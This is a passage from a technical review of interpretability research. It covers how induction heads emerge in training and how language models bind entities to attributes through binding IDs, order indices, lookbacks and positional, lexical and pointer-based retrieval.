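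The gradient explains this order. Suppose a matrix receives an input x and should raise the logit of the correct token. If the model initially gives every token the same probability and all tokens are equally often correct, one step of gradient descent adds a multiple of

Σₖ u(k) (μₖ − μ)ᵀ

where μₖ is the average input when k is the correct answer and μ is the average over all inputs. Each output is thus paired with whatever distinguishes the inputs that call for it.

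At the start of training, the second layer attends evenly to all positions, so its output matrix receives an average of the whole text. When a trigger occurs for the second time, the token that should follow it is already in that average, while other tokens are no more common than usual. The correct token's value therefore stands out, and the gradient step links that value to predicting the same token, which is the association needed for copying.

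Once copying works, attending more to a position that holds the correct token raises that token's logit, which gives the second layer's QK circuit a useful gradient. The first layer still attends evenly, so the record at that position is a mixture of all earlier tokens, including the trigger. The second layer can therefore learn to match the trigger with its weak signal in the record. After that, the loss falls further if the first layer concentrates on the preceding token, because this strengthens the trigger's signal at the right position.

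Bietti and colleagues prove that three gradient steps, one for each matrix in this order, can produce the circuit. The proof assumes unlimited data and a simplified model that learns one matrix at a time, so it explains how the order can arise but doesn't predict how long real training takes. The 50% plateau in the Omniglot task looks like the first stage, when a model can copy labels but attends to them about equally. But Singh and colleagues found that first-layer heads also contributed to the answers early in training, so the second layer's copying may not have been the only cause of the plateau.

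The trained head responded only to the trigger tokens when every sequence used the same triggers, but it responded to any repeated token when the triggers varied. Gradient descent therefore stores equality as a collection of token pairs, which covers all tokens only if the training data require it.

### Matching vectors without a vocabulary

Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, remove the possibility of learning a list of tokens. In their task, every item in the context is a new random vector, drawn from the same normal distribution. The final vector is a noisy, transformed version of one earlier vector, at a random position t₀:

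e = C e_{t₀} + noise

The model has to output the vector at position t₀ + 1, transformed by a fixed linear map. The matching vector is unusual only in its correlation with the final vector, and it has no relation to its successor that the model could memorise.

In a two-layer model reading eight 16-dimensional vectors, the loss still stayed on a plateau, then dropped sharply and levelled off near the minimum that the noise allows. Scores for the previous-token head and the induction head rose during the drop. Gonon and colleagues saw the same pattern in successful runs with up to 32 layers and, in other tests, contexts of up to 1,024 vectors. The plateau therefore doesn't depend on a vocabulary or on the statistics of language.

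The learned circuit also worked on other data. The researchers froze the attention layers of a trained model, gave it new input and output layers, and trained only the new layers on Omniglot. The model reached 90% accuracy with at most a third of the computation needed to train from scratch. Recurrent networks and several other models without attention did much worse on the original task, even with 30 times as many training steps.

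Gonon and colleagues then analysed what happens to the match late in training. They provided a perfect previous-token head and perfect copying, used exact copies without noise, and trained only the QK circuit W. The margin for a wrong position t is the amount by which the correct position outscores it:

(e_{t₀} − e_t)ᵀ W e

The softmax never gives the correct position all the weight, so larger margins keep reducing the loss. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, W grows without limit while its direction approaches that of the smallest matrix that makes every margin at least 1. The margins then grow as half the natural logarithm of the number of updates, so training 100 times longer would add about 2.3 to the smallest margin. By the earlier softmax calculation, this would be just enough to keep the correct position's attention weight the same with ten times as many positions,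 if the margin held in longer texts.

The theorem applies only to runs in which the loss goes to zero and the gradients satisfy several technical assumptions. In some experiments, W had reached a cosine similarity of only 0.8 to 0.95 with the predicted direction by the end of training. Because the other parts of the circuit are already in place, the theorem explains how a match sharpens but not why the full model first stays on a plateau.

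### Tracing induction heads to training examples

Artificial tasks show what kind of data can produce the circuit. To find out which parts of a real training corpus do so, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used influence functions, which estimate how a measurement of the model would change if one training example counted for slightly more. The influence of an example z on a measurement f is

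I(z) = −∇f ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on the example, and H describes how the loss curves as the weights change. The researchers calculated this for the weights of a single induction head, so a high value means training on the example should strengthen the head.

Chen and colleagues set f to the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token it should copy. This contribution depends on all four of the head's matrices, so it can identify examples that promote either matching or copying. The prefix-matching score measures only where a head attends, so its gradient would contain no information about the head's ability to copy, which Singh and colleagues had found to be a separate part of the circuit.

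The researchers tested the estimates by retraining Pythia language models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. For the smallest model, they scored about a million training sequences from the period when the head forms. Then they either ignored the gradients from the most influential sequences, at most about 10% of the total, or inserted extra copies of them. Ignoring them delayed or weakened the induction heads, while extra copies made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with randomly chosen sequences had little effect. The researchers selected the sequences by the copying measure but judged the results by prefix-matching scores, so the effect extends beyond the measure used for selection.

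Many of the most influential sequences were highly repetitive, including XML, LaTeX, program code, database entries and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". This agrees with Aoyama and colleagues' finding that repeated token pairs make the matching score rise faster. Sequences selected for one induction head also promoted other induction heads.

Influential sequences were spread evenly through the period, with no burst just before the heads appeared. Influential sequences from other stages of training worked about as well when substituted for them. The matching score still rose when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the window. The heads can therefore appear suddenly without a sudden change in the data, as the three-number example also predicts. Models trained with and without the influential sequences eventually reached similar scores, so these sequences mainly affected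 how quickly the heads formed.

The periods that Chen and colleagues studied ended at about update 2,000 in the 14-million-parameter model and at 800 in the 160-million-parameter one, although both used the same batch size. Aoyama and colleagues found that model size doesn't affect the timing. The two results may be compatible, because Aoyama and colleagues studied models of at least 50 million parameters and dated the beginning of the rise, whereas each of Chen and colleagues' periods extends until one chosen head is well developed.

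When the interventions strengthened or weakened the induction heads, in-context learning changed in the same direction. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the two are linked. The experiment is causal evidence that the training data affects in-context learning, but repetitive text may also improve the use of context in other ways, and retraining on it changes the whole model. The experiment therefore supports a link without showing how much of the improvement is due to the heads.

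A language model then extracted patterns from the influential sequences and wrote programs to generate similar text. By the end of the test period, adding this text had raised the induction scores of the four Pythia models by about 10–16%. Patterns found with the smallest model raised the largest model's score from 0.508 to 0.558, while patterns found with the largest model raised it only to 0.521.

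### Copying layers that already contain induction heads

Researchers can also affect the circuit by changing the model's depth during training. In depth growth, they start with a shallow model and repeatedly duplicate some of its layers, and each copy then trains separately. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) grew a language model from four layers to 36 in steps of four. They compared it with a three-billion-parameter model that had all 36 layers from the start, and trained both on the same 100 billion tokens.

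The researchers took the 12 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in the finished model and traced them back through each duplication. All 12 descended from four heads in the original four-layer model. Two of those four already had high scores before the first duplication, and ten of the 12 descended from them. The other two originally had low scores, and their descendants developed induction behaviour later. In the finished model, strong induction heads appeared at the same position in layers separated by multiples of four. The ordinary model had no comparable pattern.

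The early duplications temporarily lowered the matching scores, which recovered quickly with more training. This may be because a copied head keeps its weights but receives a somewhat different residual vector, since other copied layers have added to it. The vector can still contain the record of the preceding token, so the head has to adjust rather than learn the match from the beginning. The grown model finished with higher matching scores than the ordinary one, and removing its induction heads harmed its use of later context more than the same removal did in the ordinary model.

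Kapl and colleagues also trained smaller models on Omniglot, with labels that changed between sequences. Both the model that grew from four to 12 layers and the original four-layer model learned to use the context earlier than a model that had 12 layers throughout. The advantage may therefore come from starting with fewer layers rather than from copying layers.

In another version, each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could either read the label from the context or memorise it. Its ability to read new labels from the context rose, then gradually declined as it memorised the old ones. The grown model kept more of this ability than the 12-layer model but was worse at recalling memorised labels. Kapl and colleagues suggest that copying the early matching heads makes it harder for memorisation to displace them, though they tested the competition between memorising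 and reading from the context only on the toy task.

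## Tags that mark an entity and its attribute as a pair

The circuits described so far fetch either a matching token or something stored close to it, which isn't enough to recall who lives where. In "Anna lives in Rome. Ben lives in Oslo. The city where Ben lives is", a duplicate-token head can find the first "Ben", and an induction head can fetch the token after it, but that token is "lives". A search for cities finds both Rome and Oslo. To choose between them, the model needs information at "Oslo" that connects the city with Ben.

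If the question repeats the original wording, a head that matches several tokens could use "Ben lives in" as a prefix. Some small models often fail even with this wording. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), the top prediction was the right city 91% of the time for OLMoE 1B-7B and 79% for OLMo 1B, but only 49% for Pythia 1B. The five Pythia heads that looked most relevant from their attention patterns only slightly favored the right city, giving it 0.30 to 0.40 of their attention and the wrong one 0.20 to 0.34. They attended mainly to the start token.

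### Locating the heads that fetch a value

An early study looked for the components that fetch a value, without asking how they find it. Davies, Nadeau and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Variable Binding Circuitry with Desiderata*, gave Meta's LLaMA-13B problems that assign numbers to x and y and ask for their sum or difference. They searched all 1,640 attention heads and MLP layers for a set that meets two conditions when its activations at the final token come from another prompt:

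- If x has a different value in the other prompt, the model should give that prompt's answer.
- If the other prompt differs only in the operation, the model should keep its original answer.

The search gave each component a weight that set how much of its activation came from the other prompt. Gradient descent adjusted the weights, with a penalty that kept the number of replaced components small. This left nine heads, all in layers 11 to 19 of 40, and one later MLP layer. On new problems, these components met the first condition 84% of the time and the second 82%. They did at least as well on multiplication (84% and 91%), which the search had not used.

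The second condition was necessary. Without it, the search picked ten MLP layers, mostly late ones, that met the first condition 93% of the time but the second only 11%. These layers probably carry the finished result rather than the value of x.

These accuracies measure only the first digit of the answer. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the intervention changes the value but not the name, so it doesn't show how the components match the value to x.

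### The binding-ID hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed that the model marks each pair with an abstract tag, the binding ID. It adds the tag to both the entity and its attribute, here Ben and Oslo. To answer a question about Ben, it looks for the city that has Ben's tag. If the text introduces entity e and attribute a as pair number k, counting from zero, their residual vectors are

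Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

The f terms represent the words, and the b terms represent the tag, which depends on k but not on the words. The vectors b_E(k) and b_A(k) can be different, as long as some later comparison gives a high score when k is the same on both sides. An induction head can similarly match two different encodings of "cat".

In the main task, the context says, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand, and a question asks where one of them lives. The answer for Bob is "Bangkok", so the model also has to know Thailand's capital. Most of the experiments used LLaMA-30b. Feng and Steinhardt changed the vectors at a name or a country in every layer and kept the context's other vectors fixed, so the change could affect only how the model answered the question.

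### Swapping, moving and retagging

Feng and Steinhardt ran the model on a second context with other people and countries, then copied the vectors at its first country over those at "France". The model now answered questions about Alice with the imported country's capital, and its answers about Bob stayed the same. If "France" had relied on a stored copy of the name "Alice", the link would have broken, because the imported vectors would have contained someone else's name. Importing a name worked the same way. When they imported both, the model linked the new name to the new country, and it gave the possible answers roughly equal probabilities when asked about Alice. The pairing therefore depends on something that the first name and first country have in common across contexts.

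The model could be pairing names with countries simply by their positions in the text. LLaMA uses rotary embeddings, so Feng and Steinhardt could change a vector's apparent position without changing its content. They shifted the apparent positions of the two names until the names had swapped places. The answers hardly changed, whereas they would have reversed if the pairing had depended on token positions. Moving the countries had a small effect, because a country that appeared later became more likely whichever person the question named. Feng and Steinhardt treat this as a bias and correct for it when they calculate accuracy.

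The most direct test changes the tags. Over 500 samples, Feng and Steinhardt averaged the difference between the vectors at the second and first countries. The countries varied at random, so their own contributions cancelled, leaving

Δ_A(1) = b_A(1) − b_A(0)

Adding this difference to the vector at "France" gives f_A(France) + b_A(1), which is France with the second tag. Subtracting it from the vector at "Thailand" completes the exchange by giving Thailand the first tag. The table shows how often the answers still agreed with the original text.

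| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| on the countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| on the names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| on both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Guessing would give about 0.5, so the values near zero mean that the model reversed the pairs. Exchanging the tags on both sides restored the original answers, as expected if only agreement between tags matters. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a similar exchange at the question, estimating the vectors from half of the entities and testing them on the other half.

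### How general the tags are

In contexts with three pairs, the same method could rotate the pairings in models from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and it worked better in larger models. It also affected further reasoning, as in a task where LLaMA-65b had to work out which city a person lived in and then report the colour the text linked to that city. Swapping one set of tags reduced accuracy from 73–79% to 24–28%, and swapping both sets restored it.

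Tags from one task also worked in another. Removing the tags from three-pair versions of the capitals task reduced accuracy to about chance. Difference vectors from the same task raised accuracy to 88%, those from a task about food to 80%, and those from a task about coloured shapes to 71%. Random vectors left it at 31%. Vectors from sentences that listed all the names before all the countries raised it to 87%, so a name and its country don't have to be next to each other to receive a usable tag.

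To find out which vectors can serve as tags, Feng and Steinhardt gave both pairs in a LLaMA-13b prompt the same tag, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then added different combinations of Δ(1) and Δ(2) to the two pairs. Accuracy was near 50% when the two combinations were close together and high when they were far apart, even for combinations with negative coefficients. The usable tags therefore seem to fill a continuous subspace in which distance determines how easily the model tells two pairs apart. A query-key product would behave this way, since a small change in a vector changes the score only slightly.

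The binding-ID mechanism isn't universal. Feng and Steinhardt gave tulu-13b, a fine-tuned model, a list of answer options such as "C: Negative" and "A: Positive" before a film review. They replaced only the vectors for the "ative" in "Negative" and the space after it, using vectors from a prompt where "Negative" was labelled A. This was almost enough to swap the labels in the model's answers. Under the binding-ID hypothesis, the replacement should have had no effect, because the option had the same text and tag in both prompts. In this task, the model seems to store the label itself at the option.

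### The tag as an order index

A tag that is the same for the second pair in every context seems to encode the pair's position. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, argue that the tag is largely an order index. They gave Llama2-7B lists that assigned seven objects to seven boxes, such as the coffee in Box Z, the stone in Box M and the map in Box H. Each list ended with an unfinished clause such as "Box Z contains the". They collected the vectors at the box's label in that clause and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. In layer 8, the boxes' positions along the main direction followed the order in which the list had mentioned them.

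Dai and colleagues then moved the vector for the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one example, one step changed the answer from "coffee" to "stone", two changed it to "map", and six to "meat", the last object in the list. The steps didn't match the list exactly, since three steps gave "map" again and the fourth object never appeared. On average, each object's logit peaked at roughly the number of steps that matched its place in the list. Adding the average difference between the vectors for boxes in two places, restricted to this subspace, had a similar effect. The researchers found the same pattern in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

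The direction tracks the order of the pairs rather than simply token position. Filler such as "I will find out that" at the start moves every later token without changing the order of the pairs. The value along the main direction correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with the filler's length. In another test, a run of "ah, ah" after the first pair filled the second pair's original positions, and steps along the direction still led to the later objects.

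Dai and colleagues also tried sentences that mention the objects and boxes without connecting them, such as "I see apple, somewhere else there is Box E". The values for objects and boxes in the same position were only slightly less correlated. The direction therefore mostly encodes order, whether or not the text links the objects to the boxes. But the researchers intervened only on the final clause, so their results don't show how the model marks the pairs when it first reads them.

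### Telling a tag from an index

It is hard to tell whether the tags are arbitrary or encode order, because the first name usually goes with the first value. Feng and Steinhardt's position test can't settle this, since it leaves any order index already written into the residual stream unchanged. An arbitrary tag would only have to differ from the other tags in the same text, so a model could use new tags in each text. If it did, averaging over 500 contexts would cancel the tags, and the difference vectors would have no effect. The vectors do have an effect, so the tags must recur in the same order from one context to the next.

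The remaining question is whether a value's index records its own place or the place of the name it belongs to. In "Anna and Ben have moved. Ben now lives in Rome and Anna in Oslo," Anna is the first person and Rome is the first city. If each index recorded only the word's own place, the model would wrongly match Anna with Rome. If Oslo instead takes Anna's index, the index works as a tag that marks the two as a pair.

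There is some evidence that the index follows the pairing. Some of the 2024 lists put several objects in one box, so the fourth object could belong to the second box. Objects and boxes that belonged together still tended to be closer along the ordering direction than other combinations.

A follow-up by Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, used longer texts in which each person had several attributes, such as a birthplace and a current home. People and relations were each numbered in the order they were introduced, and a linear regression could recover both numbers from the vector at a city's name. Two to five directions were enough for this in Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The cities formed a grid when plotted along the two main directions, with one cell for each combination of person and relation. When the researchers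 moved a city's vector across the grid, the city's logit was highest in its own cell. Disturbing the vectors along these directions reduced accuracy much more than disturbing them along random ones.

In some of these texts, the attributes of later people came in a different order from those of the first person. Each relation kept its number even when its place in the list changed. A regression fitted to one ordering explained about 80% of the variation in the other. Attributes with similar relations, such as "works as" and "serves as", also had similar coordinates. A simple count of mentions would explain neither result. These results are consistent with the model assigning an index to each person or relation when the text introduces it, then reusing that index as a tag. The texts were synthetic, and the researchers didn't study how the model assigns the numbers.

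### Finding the match in query-key space

Feng and Steinhardt suggested that attention heads compare the tags, but they didn't identify any such heads. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, developed a method for finding such comparisons in the queries and keys of a single head. They collect query-key pairs in which a chosen feature matches and pairs in which it differs, while keeping other features the same. For each pair they form the matrix q kᵀ, which contains every component of the query multiplied by every component of the key. They then average the matrices in each group and subtract:

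ΔC = E[q kᵀ | match] − E[q kᵀ | no match]

Suppose a query is (z, w) and a key is (z′, w′), where each number is 1 or −1 and z is the feature of interest. The product z z′ is always 1 in matching pairs and −1 in the others. If w and w′ are independent of everything else, the other products average zero in both groups. The only nonzero entry in ΔC is then a 2 in the cell for z and z′, so ΔC isolates the comparison between them.

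In a real head, the feature can be spread over many components. A singular value decomposition therefore rewrites the matrix as

ΔC = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

where each uᵢ is a direction among the queries and each vᵢ is a direction among the keys. Lee and colleagues estimate the feature's number of dimensions by counting how many terms account for 99% of the sum of the squared σᵢ.

Since q · k is the trace of q kᵀ, the trace of ΔC is the average attention score of matching pairs minus that of the others, before scaling. Each term of the decomposition contributes σᵢ (uᵢ · vᵢ) to this difference. A term with a large σᵢ adds nothing if its two directions are perpendicular, so the decomposition alone doesn't prove that the head uses the feature.

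Lee and colleagues first tested the method on small heads trained on data with two known features. It recovered the right number of dimensions when the head had room for both features. When the head didn't have room, the features shared dimensions and the method couldn't separate them reliably.

They then gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct lists of nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a particular object. Nine heads found the right box at least 30% of the time. The researchers isolated order by shuffling the list while always asking about the same object. They isolated the object's name by comparing the key at the right box with the key at the same box in a copy of the prompt that named a different object, such as "pen" instead of "jam". Of the 128 dimensions in each head, the order component usually had two or three and the name component nine or ten.

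The name component means that the key at a box's label contains a trace of the object in that box. This goes beyond the original binding-ID hypothesis, in which nothing at that position affects the answer except the label and the tag. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) had already criticised earlier accounts of retrieval by position for testing it too narrowly or fitting intervention results poorly.

To check that the heads use these components, Lee and colleagues swapped them between the keys of the correct box and a randomly chosen wrong box. Over 1,000 test prompts, swapping either component moved some of the attention to the wrong box, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random subspaces of the same size had almost no effect. The order component also worked for objects they hadn't asked about when estimating it. They also obtained results for Qwen 3-4B Instruct. But these tests measured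 attention, not the model's answers, and in an example they broke down, part of the score came from neither component. The method also requires choosing a feature in advance.

### Changing both sides of the match

Lee and colleagues intervened only on the keys. If a head compares tags, changing its query to match should cancel the effect. Oh and Demberg tested this in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), using prompts that swap the contents of two boxes and then ask about one of them. They selected heads that determine where the model retrieves the answer. They then used average differences to change the tag in the query, in the keys at boxes and objects, or in both. The table shows how much each intervention changed the log ratio of attention on the wrong pair to attention on the right one.

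| Model | Query changed | Keys changed | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 2.66 | 2.08 | −0.12 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.26 | 0.29 | −0.04 |
| Llama3.2-3B | −0.46 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.18 | 1.20 | 0.98 |

In Gemma2-9B, changing the query multiplied the ratio by about 14 and shifted the logits towards the wrong object. Changing both sides cancelled the effect on attention, which is good evidence of a match between tags. Gemma3-12B shows the same pattern, but the effects are small.

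In the Llama models, changing the query had little effect and didn't cancel the change to the keys. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' interventions on Llama 3.1-8B, which also worked through the keys. They found that queries and keys for the same place in the list line up, but didn't test whether changing the query redirects attention. The Llama heads may use a different comparison, or Oh and Demberg's averages may miss part of the tag, since their method relies on each change of tag corresponding to a fixed direction.

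## Recalling a bound entity by position, by name or by pointer

A tag that links Ben to Oslo is useful only if it also reaches the end of the question, where the model has to answer. In short lists, models mainly carry forward the queried item's position in the list. In longer lists, where they easily confuse neighbouring positions, they also search for the queried word itself or follow a pointer to the answer.

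### Finding what is in a box

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave Llama-7B lists of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", followed by "Box F contains the". The list names each object before its box, but the unfinished sentence names the box first, so the model can't answer by continuing a repeated phrase. The model was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing.

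Path patching identified 72 heads that reach the same accuracy when averages replace the outputs of all the others. The heads form a chain:

- At the earlier mention of the queried box, a few heads gather information from the surrounding clause.
- At the box's label in the question, other heads use this information to detect the position of the right object.
- At the final token, a further set receives the position and passes it on.
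- Value-fetching heads, also at the final token, use the position in their queries to find the object and copy it.

To check what information the heads carry, the researchers replaced the heads' outputs with those from a prompt with other boxes and objects. If the original prompt asks about the first box and the other prompt asks about the third, a head that carries a position should make the model name the third object in the original list. About 70% of the heads that detect or pass on the position contributed to this effect.

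Two versions of the model fine-tuned on arithmetic, one by other researchers and one by the team, got 82% of the questions right. The same 72 heads alone reached 72–73% in these versions. Copying the outputs of the value-fetching heads from a fine-tuned version into the original model made it do as well as the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning had therefore strengthened an existing circuit.

The boxes' contents never change in these lists. Oh and Demberg allowed only one swap per prompt, and they left repeated swaps and adding or removing objects to future work.

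### The lookback

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a general pattern behind this kind of recall, called a lookback. The model copies a piece of reference information, such as an order index, to two places. One copy, the address, sits beside the payload, which is the content the model may need later. The other copy, the pointer, goes to the token where the model needs that content. An attention head makes its query from the pointer and its key from the address. If they match, the head copies the payload to the pointer's token. This is called dereferencing the pointer.

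The study used stories in which, for example, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, followed by a question about what one of them believes a container holds. Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers with two lookbacks. By layers 33–38, the vector at each drink contains the order indices of its character and container, which serve as the address, and the drink's own index, which is the payload. The question supplies matching indices, so the first lookback brings the drink's index to the final token. The second lookback, in layers 52–56, uses that index to fetch the drink.

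One experiment distinguishes a drink's index from the drink itself. In the original story, beer came first and coffee second, and the right answer was coffee. In another story, tea came first and was the right answer. The researchers replaced the vector at the original story's final token with the corresponding vector from the other story. In layers 34–52, this made the model answer "beer", which was the right answer in neither story. The vector must therefore have encoded the index of the first drink, not the drink itself. After layer 56, the same replacement made the model answer "tea".

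A second experiment shows that the address contains order rather than names. The researchers reversed the two sentences of a story, then replaced the vector at each drink with the one at the same drink in the reversed version. Each drink still belonged to the same person, so if the address contained names, the answer would not have changed. But replacing the vectors in layers 33–38 made the model answer with the other drink.

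Some stories also stated whether one character could see the other's actions. Changing only the vectors in that sentence affected the answer when the change was made in layers 10–23, and changing only the vectors in the later question affected it after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither change worked reliably alone, but making both did. A lookback would behave this way, because changing only the address or only the pointer leaves the two mismatched. These experiments used 80 stories with only two characters each, and the model had answered the questions about all of them correctly.

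Lookbacks and induction heads both match information stored beside the answer with information at the position where the model needs the answer. Prakash and colleagues argue that the two differ fundamentally, because an induction circuit copies a token's identity only to the position after it. But the circuit doesn't need a second copy, since the repeated token already contains its own identity, so the two designs differ less than this argument suggests.

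Models also seem to retrieve a binding when it is needed instead of keeping it ready. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), two entities each had one colour in reality and another in a painting. A probe on an entity's token could read that entity's colours only slightly better than the other entity's, and the difference vanished within about 16 filler sentences. A probe can miss information that the model uses, so this is weaker evidence than the interventions.

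### What each mechanism matches

In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger propose that models combine three ways of finding an answer. Suppose the text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is "What does Tim love?"

The positional mechanism determines that Tim is in the fourth group and matches that index with the one stored at "tea". The lexical mechanism matches the name "Tim" with a trace of "Tim" at "tea". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer that came from "tea" and points back to it.

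The lexical mechanism is the most similar to induction, but the record of the earlier word has to reach the word bound to it, which may be anywhere in the clause rather than just the next token.

The lexical mechanism can't answer "Who loves tea?" because attention reaches only backwards. The vector at "Tim" can't contain information about the later "tea", so a head that searches for "tea" has nothing to match at "Tim".

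Information can still flow from "Tim" to "tea", so the model can copy a pointer to "Tim" into the vector at "tea" when it reads the list. When the question mentions tea, the model attends to the earlier "tea" and copies the pointer to the final token. Attention then follows the pointer to "Tim" and retrieves the name.

### One patch, three answers

All three mechanisms normally give the same answer, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of prompts to tell them apart. The first prompt is the one above, which asks about Tim. The second is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copy the vector at the final token of the second prompt into the first, just before the model retrieves its answer. The model's answer then depends on which information in the vector it uses.

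| Information in the copied vector | Match in the first prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| position: second group | Joe loves jam | jam |
| queried name: Ann | Ann loves ale | ale |
| pointer to "pie" | Pete loves pie | pie |

If the copied vector has no effect, the model still answers "tea".

The answer "pie" is also correct for the second prompt, so the copied vector might already contain the answer instead of a pointer. To test this, the researchers changed "Ann loves pie" to "Ann loves cod" in the second prompt. If the vector contained the answer, the model should say "cod". A pointer should not produce "cod", because the word does not appear in the first prompt.

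In tests on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, copying the vector at the layer before retrieval didn't produce the absent word, but copying it one layer later did. The earlier failure therefore can't be explained by saying that the model never outputs a word missing from the text. Blocking attention to the answer's position stopped the pointer from working before retrieval, but had no effect once the model had retrieved the answer.

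The pointer still leads to "pie" when the word moves from the second group to the third, so it can't be just a position in the list and seems to identify the word itself. If so, the last step is an equality match between the pointer and the word it came from.

Further attention-blocking tests support the account of how the pointer reaches the question. When the answer came first in its group, the researchers blocked attention in layers 8–12 from the queried word in the question to its earlier copy and the token after that copy, and accuracy fell to 6%. When the answer came after the queried word, accuracy was still 90% with attention from the queried word to all the listed entities blocked in every layer. The lexical mechanism needs only the word in the question, whereas the reflexive mechanism must first find the earlier copy, which is the same match that a duplicate-token head makes.

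### Position becomes unreliable in long lists

With 20 groups in the list, position almost completely determined Gemma 2 2B's answers when the copied vector pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many other answers matched none of the three predictions, but most of these came from groups close to the one position indicated, so the model's position information there was only approximate.

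The other two mechanisms, lexical and reflexive, had more influence in the middle of the list. In groups of three words, the model relied mostly on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first in its group, on the lexical mechanism when it came last, and on both when it came second.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks, but only Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B on the full set of ten tasks, which ranged from sports and transport to Python dictionaries. The results also held when each group in the list used a randomly chosen wording. In the Qwen family, position was more effective in larger models.

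The findings help explain why earlier studies found mainly positional matching. In a list of two, every group is first or last, and matching by position works best for those groups. This may be why Feng and Steinhardt's two-pair experiments showed no sign that the value carried a copy of the name. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues increased the list from 3 to 20 groups, matching by position became steadily less effective for groups in the middle.

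A list with more groups also contains more tokens, which could have caused the decline. To test this, the researchers added filler to shorter lists until they had as many tokens as a list of 20 groups. The results stayed close to those without filler, so the number of groups mattered more than the number of tokens over this range.

One possible cause is the geometry of the residual stream. A probe could identify the first and last groups from their vectors, but it confused the middle ones, especially in longer lists. Lee and colleagues found a few dimensions for order, and these don't appear to increase in number as the list grows, so more positions have to share the same small space. Those in the middle have neighbours on both sides. Names may be easier to tell apart because their component has more dimensions.

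### A formula that combines the mechanisms

To see whether the three mechanisms are enough to explain the model's answers, Gur-Arieh and colleagues fitted a formula to its behaviour under these interventions. Let i_P, i_L and i_R be the groups indicated by position, by the queried word and by the pointer. The logit of the candidate answer in group i is

Yᵢ = w_pos N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] 1{i = i_L} + w_ref[i_R] 1{i = i_R}

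N is a bell curve centred on i_P. The expression 1{…} equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each raise only one candidate. Their weights depend on the group they indicate. The width of the bell curve also varies along a list of n groups:

σ = α (i_P/n)² + β (i_P/n) + γ

In the example with four people, i_P is 2, i_L is 1 and i_R is 3. Jam gets the peak of the bell curve. Ale and pie are next to jam, so each gets the same smaller amount from the curve. Ale also gets the lexical weight, and pie also gets the reflexive weight. Tea is two groups from the curve's centre and gets only what the curve adds there.

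The researchers carried out 150 interventions for each of the 8,000 combinations of i_P, i_L and i_R in a list of 20. They averaged the model's probabilities for each combination and used 70% of the averages to fit the formula. The table compares the formula's predictions with those of simpler versions for Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians. It uses Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no overlap.

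| Prediction | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| full formula | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| no positional term | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| no lexical term | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| no reflexive term | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| bell curve only | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| all probability on group i_P | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

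The full formula averages a similarity of 0.95. An exact positional rule, which puts all the probability on group i_P, averages about 0.44. That is worse than the 0.50 for a uniform guess, because the rule's similarity is low when the model gives that group little probability. For example, if the model gives it 20%, the similarity is only 0.39, however the model divides the other 80%.

This comparison understates the role of position. A bell curve alone scores between 0.69 and 0.84, so much of the improvement comes from allowing the position to be approximate. The rest comes from the lexical and reflexive terms. The table shows the same dependence on the answer's position as the interventions did. Results were similar for Qwen2.5 7B and for a sports task, with the full formula scoring between 0.92 and 0.95.

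The formula adds the three terms, although the mechanisms also affect one another. The lexical signal was stronger when it pointed near the positional group and weaker when it pointed near the reflexive group. The high scores suggest that these interactions change the average predictions only slightly.

The interventions also create conflicts that ordinary questions don't. When they made position agree with the pointer or with the queried word, the model consistently gave the answer that both signals supported. An imprecise position can therefore still help the model if a more exact signal supports the same answer.

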